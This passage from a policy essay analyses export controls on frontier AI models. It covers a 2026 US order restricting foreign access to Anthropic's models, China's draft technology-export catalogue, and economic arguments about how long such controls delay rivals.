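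BIS had considered ordinary software of this kind long before. In its opinion on "Cloud-based Storefronts", which BIS's *Advisory Opinions* dates to 24 November 2014, it found "no export of software" when customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* credits this opinion with letting online software companies grow without treating each customer's visit as a possible export. The firm also points out that BIS's opinions on cloud computing answered specific questions about providers' duties, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The agency could probably have taken a different view of a new kind of software, but companies had relied on the old view for more than a decade and might reasonably have expected a warning.

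The government faced another obstacle with foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The order had a much stronger legal basis for foreign Anthropic engineers who work directly with the weights.

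According to the essay, the government is likely to reply that access can reveal the model after all, through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can partly do with enough effort. The rules still expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that distillation is a similarly slow extraction, so the mere possibility of it should not make chatting with a model a release either.

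The comparison works well for an ordinary customer, whose few hundred questions reveal almost nothing about how to build the model. It is less convincing for a company that sends 13 million requests through disguised accounts, because that company's whole purpose is to extract the model's abilities. This would justify controls on bulk extraction, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a foreign student asking for help with an essay.

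Rozenshtein considers a control on the models' answers instead, some of which, such as instructions for certain hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. This would avoid the argument about release, since the customer plainly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not single out any kind of output. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

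The case for the government rests partly on the purpose of export controls. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to give BIS power over access, but a weaker reason to think BIS already had that power.

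In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. Legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims, but BIS had for years told companies in its own opinions that it lacked this one, which supports Mayer Brown's reading. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips does not resolve the question either, because it licenses shipments of the chips, which are undisputedly exports.

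### What the shutdown tested

The order clearly showed that a government can enforce a control on a hosted model. The R Street Institute later argued that such controls need a physical chokepoint, but Anthropic's control over its own service had served the same purpose. The company was easy to find, its managers were within reach of American courts, and it could cut off access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own website. BIS needed no inspectors, because anyone with an account could check compliance by trying to use the model. SAP, by contrast, took years after its auditors' first warning to block downloads from Iran.

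The order did much worse at separating foreigners from Americans. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to R Street, a cloud service typically knows a customer's email address, internet address and some registration details. An internet address gives a rough location, which is a poor guide to nationality. A check based on location would mistake a French engineer in Seattle for an American and an American on holiday in Paris for a foreigner. Users can also disguise their location with commonly available software.

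Checking passports would not have been enough to identify foreign persons, because the export rules count a French citizen on a US work visa as a foreign person but not one with US permanent residency. Anthropic would also have had to check immigration papers. For business accounts, it would have had to ask the customer who was using the model, and that customer might have built a product on it for thousands of other people, as Legion had.

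Mistakes could have been expensive. If Anthropic had quickly set up a check that wrongly admitted 10,000 foreign users, an error rate of one in 10,000 across a hundred million accounts, and BIS had treated each as a separate violation, the maximum administrative fines would have come to about $3.7 billion (10,000 × $374,474). BIS probably would not have sought anything close to that, but a lawyer with 90 minutes to advise the company would still have been unlikely to recommend taking the risk.

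With months to prepare, Anthropic could have done better by checking identity documents, as banks do for millions of customers, although this would have inconvenienced its customers and reduced their privacy. The checks would have excluded most honest foreigners but been less effective against the military-intelligence users whom Lutnick named, because the resellers who allegedly supplied Claude to Chinese companies could have looked for Americans willing to lend their identities. The total shutdown left resellers with no service to sell, but it also cut off all American users.

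The 26 June letter was more practical because it allowed access by organisation. Anthropic only had to check whether a customer was on the government's list, and the customer's foreign employees could use the model too. This was feasible for Mythos 5, which was already limited to selected organisations, but it would be very hard for a public chatbot. The arrangement lasted four days before Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, which was too short a time to learn whether the approved organisations kept others from using the model.

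The episode also did not test whether a government can control model weights once they have been copied. Lutnick's letter would have required a licence to send the weights abroad, but nobody is known to have tried to send them. The authorities did not have to detect a secret transfer, trace a leaker or prosecute anyone. If a foreign intelligence service had already copied Mythos 5, it could have kept running the model during the 18 days when Anthropic's customers could not use it.

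The shutdown also could not take back what customers had received between 9 and 12 June, and three days is long enough to collect a good deal of training data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Fable had been offline for about half of the 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's. If the accusation is true, the order may have delayed the distillation but did not prevent it.

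The government gained more from the order than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also wrongly blocks routine programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for joint research. The order was thus partly a way to bargain over safeguards, which a government can do only while the developer still runs the model.

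Kessler defended it partly on these grounds. He told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That fits Kessler's view, but OpenAI may have cooperated for other reasons.

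His critics on the committee objected to regulating by private letter. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, wanted public rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This made it easy to suspect that the order was a punishment. That suspicion matters for enforcement because developers have more reason to report their own security problems if they expect fair treatment.

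### Whether users moved to open-weight models

Critics also argued that the order would drive customers to models that no government can switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites several announcements. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

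These announcements show that rivals saw a marketing opportunity, but not that customers switched. Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes time, so Z.ai must have been preparing it well before Lutnick wrote his letter. At most, the order affected when and how the company announced it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's best-known figure has a similar problem. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so the order cannot have caused it. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching models easy. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing foreign customers' use of American models just before and after the shutdown, and ideally again several months later,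 since a large company may take that long to change suppliers.

The argument about incentives is stronger than the figures. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. If a hospital or bank had built a system on Fable, a letter between two other parties could disable it on a Friday night. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers does not carry that risk, so a cautious customer would keep one ready even if it is less capable. Spencer Fane advises companies to write plans for a replacement model into their contracts.

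The control's effect also depends on what these users would switch to. Someone who wants help writing software may find GLM-5.2 an acceptable substitute, and the United States then loses a customer and the ability to watch for misuse. But a person planning a sophisticated cyberattack would lose much more by switching, because in July the best open-weight models were still far behind the best American ones at hacking. A control on access might keep dangerous abilities from some attackers while costing American companies a lot of harmless business.

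The order also locked some engineers out of their own companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban locked out most of the laboratories' engineers. This is an overstatement, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, to whom the ban did not apply. But Rozenshtein points out that the engineers it did apply to may have included some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the bypass. The 2025 rule had exempted such engineers, and Lutnick did the same in his second letter, though only for Mythos 5.

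### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft, Announcement No. 48, adds 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted one, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The state newspaper China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gave the aims as national security, protecting core technologies and continued openness.

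The draft would restrict the export of a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten models in the world. BIS chose the same computation threshold in 2025. The parameter test can cover models that the computation test misses, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, a model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴, operations by the standard estimate. The draft would cover this model even though its training took less than a tenth of the computation threshold.

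The Chinese ministries also had to decide whether remote use of a model counts as an export, a question that had caused much trouble in Washington. They took the view BIS held before June. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an API does not receive an export, but a company that installs the model on servers abroad makes one. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between providing access and transferring technology. The draft excludes published models.

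| | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two named models from one company | Any unpublished model that meets one of three tests |
| A foreigner uses the model through an API | Licence needed | Not an export |
| The developer installs a copy abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Who first decides that a model is covered | The Commerce Department | The exporter |
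| Status in early December 2026 | Withdrawn | Draft, with a registration duty already in force |

The Chinese approach is easier for developers to comply with. A developer can serve customers anywhere without asking about their nationality, and it needs a licence only to put a copy of the weights in another country, which it would know it was doing. The draft also leaves Chinese AI companies free to compete for the foreign customers whom the June order unsettled. However, China gives up the power that the United States used so quickly, at least under this catalogue. A foreign competitor could distil a Chinese model through its API without the weights being exported.

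The exclusion for published models leaves a large gap. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the parameter threshold, but Moonshot published its weights, so anyone abroad can still download it. The draft would therefore not restrict the main way foreigners now get Chinese weights. A developer would need permission to give its model to a single bank in Singapore, but would not need permission under this catalogue to publish the weights for everyone. Few companies would publish a valuable closed model just to avoid an application, since they would then have nothing exclusive to sell.

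The draft matters more for what Chinese companies might do later. If they begin to keep their best models closed, as American developers do, the control would already be in place. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries which rely on open-weight models as a hedge are more exposed to politics than they may think. Nobody can recall the copies these countries already have, but those copies will become outdated, and new ones depend on companies under the Chinese government's authority.

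### Exporters that classify their own models

Under the Chinese system, the exporter first decides whether its technology matches an entry in the catalogue, as American companies do for most products. This saves officials much work, but the government may never hear about a model whose developer has mistakenly or dishonestly classified it as below the thresholds.

Officials could catch a false classification most easily when the test is the number of parameters, because anyone with access to the file can count them. Training computation cannot be read from the file, so an inspector would have to work it out from the developer's records and chips, as under the 2025 rule. A company could also legally design a model to stay just under a threshold, at 1.9 trillion parameters for example, which would barely affect what the model could do.

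A global ranking is public but unstable. The top ten differs between leaderboards, and a model may drop out within weeks as rivals release better ones. Unless the ministries carefully define which ranking counts and on what date, a developer could pick the most convenient leaderboard, or keep an unreleased model off all of them and argue that it has no rank. However, a ranking test adapts as models improve, unlike a threshold based on a fixed number of operations.

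Registration could make up for some of these weaknesses. EconoTimes reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, although the new catalogue entries are still a proposal. Officials could search the register for misclassified models if it includes transfers that exporters consider unrestricted, but a register of only the transfers exporters already think are sensitive would leave out the cases that most need checking. Neither version would list a transfer that someone is deliberately hiding. As in the United States, few companies have such models, so officials could also ask each of them where its copies are.

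The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirement for weights has not yet taken effect. No known case shows how China would enforce it.

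## The defence that controls need only delay

No export control on weights could stop every theft, and one that covers only the weights would not stop distillation. Defenders of controls mostly accept this, but argue that a control can still be worth having if it delays rivals, raises their costs, or leaves fewer copies to steal. A year's delay could give software companies time to fix the flaws a new model can find, or let a developer release a better model before a rival catches up.

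### Falling costs and the people who want the capability

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, examines what determines such a delay. Once somebody has shown that an AI system can do something, the cost of reproducing that ability tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's framework, each state, company or criminal group tries to acquire the ability if it is worth more to them than it costs.

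As the cost of acquiring the ability falls, more actors find it worthwhile. A government may accept some of them having it, such as allies and trusted companies, but it has to stop the others. The number it has to stop keeps growing, and so does the work of enforcement. The controls can therefore weaken even if the policy does not change, and they fail if enforcement takes more than the government can sustain.

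A control that raises the cost of an ability mainly affects actors who value the ability at not much more than its original cost. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to acquire and a control doubles the price. A criminal group that values it at $150 million gives up, while a state that values it at $5 billion pays the higher price. In this respect, the delay argument is weakest against states, the adversaries that governments talk about most.

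### How long a cost barrier lasts

A simple calculation shows how much time falling costs leave. If the cost starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of k every year, it reaches a lower cost C₁ after

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln k

years. As an illustration, take an ability that costs $1 billion to reproduce today and becomes affordable to many more groups at $10 million. If the cost falls threefold a year, that takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The same formula gives the extra time that a control buys by doubling the cost, which is ln 2 / ln k.

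| Yearly fall in cost | Time from $1 billion to $10 million | Extra time if a control doubles the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| Fivefold | 2.9 years | 5.2 months |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 3.6 months |

The best-known estimate of the real rate at which the cost falls covers better algorithms but not cheaper chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls 2.8-fold each year and would take 4.4 years to fall a hundredfold. Across the plausible range, a hundredfold fall would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Cheaper chips would shorten these times. The estimate also rests on data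 that end in 2023 and on how well models predict text, so the current rate for an ability like hacking could be quite different.

These figures support protecting weights more than they support making it more expensive for rivals to build their own models. A thief avoids the cost of reproducing the model. RAND's scale of attackers puts the budget for a routine operation by a leading state's cyber agency at up to $10 million. If such an operation succeeded against the billion-dollar model in the illustration, the thief would have the model at once, instead of waiting 4.2 years for the cost of reproducing it to fall to $10 million. Preventing the theft would preserve that whole delay, but there is no delay to preserve if others can already match the model, which is why BIS tied its 2025 threshold to the best open models.

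### When enforcement costs too much

The cost of enforcement can grow faster than any likely budget. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five actors would pay $1 billion for an ability, and that the number of such actors grows tenfold whenever the price falls tenfold. The government tolerates the first five and spends $2 million a year watching each of the others. BIS's enforcement unit has $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year, enough to watch 61 actors if it did nothing else. If the price fell threefold a year, that budget would be too small after about 2.3 years. The $301 million that the head of BIS requested for 2027, about two and a half times as much, would be enough for about 3.1 years, or roughly nine months longer.

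Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. A control on unpublished weights partly meets this standard, because officials watch the few companies that hold the weights rather than everyone who wants them. But the advantage shrinks as more companies, many of them abroad, train comparable models.

Sytsma would use the time gained to work on safeguards, defences and the particular inputs needed to turn a model's abilities into harm. For a biological weapon, these inputs might include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the models no longer are. This makes delay a more respectable goal than it sounds, but only if someone uses the time to build defences, a condition that defenders of controls don't always mention. Otherwise the harm arrives later and may be just as bad.

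### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction can also delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that has a model useful for both attack and defence, and must choose between controlled access and publishing the weights. While access is restricted, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one, distil one or wait for a foreign company to release one. The probability that a group has found a substitute by time t is

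P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and 1/λ is its average wait. In Commey's starting example, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender only 50%. The restriction gives adversaries an advantage over time exactly when their λ is higher.

That doesn't settle whether to restrict the model. Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few ways of finding a substitute and so gain most from publication. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was the best policy in 44% of cases, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31%, and controlled access in 18%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in only 8% of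 cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

The model fits some export controls better than others. The US order of June 2026 cut foreign defenders off from two AI models altogether, the situation Commey worries about. The 2025 rule would have let them use American models through an API. A hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company might still have needed its own copy of a model, but most defenders would have lost little.

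Commey's formula for the head start is a useful check on claims that any delay is better than none. If defenders need two years on average to put a model to work and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. If defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, the chance of success rises to 70%. If a government wants to give defenders time, it would help to know how quickly they can put a model to work.

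### Stolen weights still need chips

Defenders of controls also reply that weights are useless without chips to run them, so controls on chips may limit what a thief can do with a stolen file. The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party argued in 2026 that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, and that this leaves it with weaker chips, lagging models and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

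How far this protects a stolen model depends on how many chips the model needs. American developers don't generally publish the sizes of their best models, so Kimi K3 is the most useful guide. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a briefing on political risk, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. Its published weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 12 chips. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling, which is why the user who ran it on H200s used 16. A model with the same number of parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 20.

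Renting the larger set of older chips that Hyperstack used would cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. RAND assumes that a criminal syndicate can spend up to $1 million on a single attack, so a syndicate could afford to run a model it stole.

Serving a whole country would take far more chips. If one 16-chip cluster can answer 100 people at once, a service answering a million people at once would need 10,000 clusters, or 160,000 chips. The figure of 100 is an assumption, but the difference in scale is real. A shortage of chips could keep a rival from using a stolen model across its economy or running huge numbers of AI agents, but it would hardly hinder a small team that wanted to break into computer networks.

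Smuggling widens this gap between large and small users. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, and traders have allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for China. Smuggling 160,000 chips would take a large, continuing operation, whereas 16 chips fit into two servers.

A Chinese buyer may not need to smuggle the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how new US licensing in January reopened a path for selling China H200s, the same chips on which that user ran Kimi K3. A government that relies on chip controls to contain stolen weights has to keep those controls in place, and Washington has treated them as negotiable.

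Renting foreign hardware avoids the need to bring chips across the border. CNAS lists remote access to such hardware among the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power, and Just Security also describes their use of overseas data centres. A thief would run some risk in loading a stolen model onto rented machines, since the owner might notice or receive a warrant. But BIS's November 2026 cloud rule targets clusters many times larger than 16 chips.

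Some models need little hardware to run. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in 2025 runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, Commey notes, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have. Neither is a frontier model today. But if small models gain the abilities that now require a cluster, chip controls will no longer limit who can use those abilities, though they may still limit who can train the next generation.

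The argument about chips can also be used against controls on weights. CEPA said in August 2026 that American and Chinese models were approaching parity and that computing power had become the deciding factor. If so, a Chinese company would gain more from buying chips to run its own model than from stealing an American one, and officials with a limited budget should spend it on controlling chips. The premise of near parity is too broad, since Kimi K3 was still well behind American models at hacking that July. CEPA's reasoning seems right for skills where the gap has closed.

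### Where a control can still take hold

Khawam argued in Lawfare in September 2026 that export controls work "only at the right chokepoints", and that they stop working once developers publish their weights and lose control of them. "Chokepoint" usually refers to physical supply chains, but it fits closed weights reasonably well, because a regulator can intervene when a developer decides to install a copy abroad.

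Once a model's weights are published, governments can control only the hardware. American Action Forum traces how US controls have spread over the years from chips to chipmaking equipment, with Dutch and Japanese help since 2022, and then to cloud computing and AI models. Sytsma recommends controls that do not become much more expensive to check as demand for the technology grows, and these controls meet that standard because each involves a limited number of companies.

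Khawam's position is modest. It leaves out every model whose developer chooses to publish the weights, including the best Chinese ones. It also offers little protection against spies, because they would not apply for a licence. The control works when someone has to decide whether to transfer the weights and has something to lose by breaking the rules.

### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics reply that the delay is too short to justify the drawbacks of the controls. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites the reversal of the June order as evidence that a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the idea that the United States can capture most of AI's economic benefits by keeping its best models for itself.

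The trade specialist William Reinsch compares the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he prefers running faster. A government can do both. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls were important to preserving America's lead (*AI and the American Dream*), and that view does not require American companies to slow down. Reinsch's comparison has more force when controls also harm American companies, as they did when Anthropic had to switch off two products for its own American customers.

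The largest drawback may be the loss of foreign users. Shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, but would redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models, according to an August 2026 article in Just Security. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will adapt whatever open models they can get.

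Such users may not come back when a control ends, even if the delay was short. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecommunications, where the supplier gives something away, sells the products around it and profits from the customer's dependence. A ministry that has trained its staff and built its software around a Chinese model has reasons to keep using it, even if a better American one becomes available a year later.

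This is a strong objection to restrictions on publishing weights and to sudden bans on access such as the June order, although the evidence that users left that month comes mostly from rivals' announcements. It is much weaker against a control that covers only secret weights and leaves the API open, because customers abroad would keep using the same American models. American developers could lose customers that want to run a model on their own servers, but the 2025 rule exempted many of those in allied countries.

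### Whether anyone has measured the delay

The delay caused by a control is the time between the date a rival would otherwise have got an ability and the date it actually gets it. Nobody can observe the first date, but researchers can observe the lag between the best closed models and the first open or foreign model to match them. That lag varies with the ability being tested. AKE's evaluators put Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind only two other models, but on the hacking tests it was far behind the American leaders.

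Most of that lag would exist without any law, because developers of closed models keep their weights secret for commercial reasons. The effect of a control is whatever it adds to their own efforts. A rough formula is

D = (p₀ − p₁) × L

where p₀ is the chance that a rival obtains a new model's weights without the control, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is how long the rival would otherwise need to match the model. If a control cut the chance from 20% to 10% and matching the model took a year, the average delay would be a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. That average describes an unusual bet. Nine times in ten the control would make no difference, and the tenth time it would save the full year.

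Nobody appears to have published measurements of p₀ or p₁, or any other estimate of the delay that export controls on weights have caused. The 2025 rule, the June order and China's draft are not known to have stopped any transfer of weights, so there has been very little to measure.

Controls on chips have a longer record than controls on weights. Analysts can count chips, compare countries' shares of computing power and ask how much bigger China's share would have been without the controls. CNAS attributes a large and growing Chinese deficit in computing power to the controls. But that deficit does not convert directly into months of delay, because smuggling, distillation and Chinese engineering all affect how quickly a shortage of chips leads to weaker models. An estimate of the delay from chip controls would also not apply to weights, because chip controls slow a rival's own training,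 while weight controls matter only if they stop a transfer that would otherwise have happened.

Better evidence is possible. Commey suggests estimating, for each group of users, how long it would take to find an adequate substitute and how much ability a release would add by a stated date. A government that required security conditions could also count the people and sites with access to each model's weights before and after the rule took effect, and commission the same simulated thefts both times. The change in their success rate would come closest to measuring p₀ − p₁.
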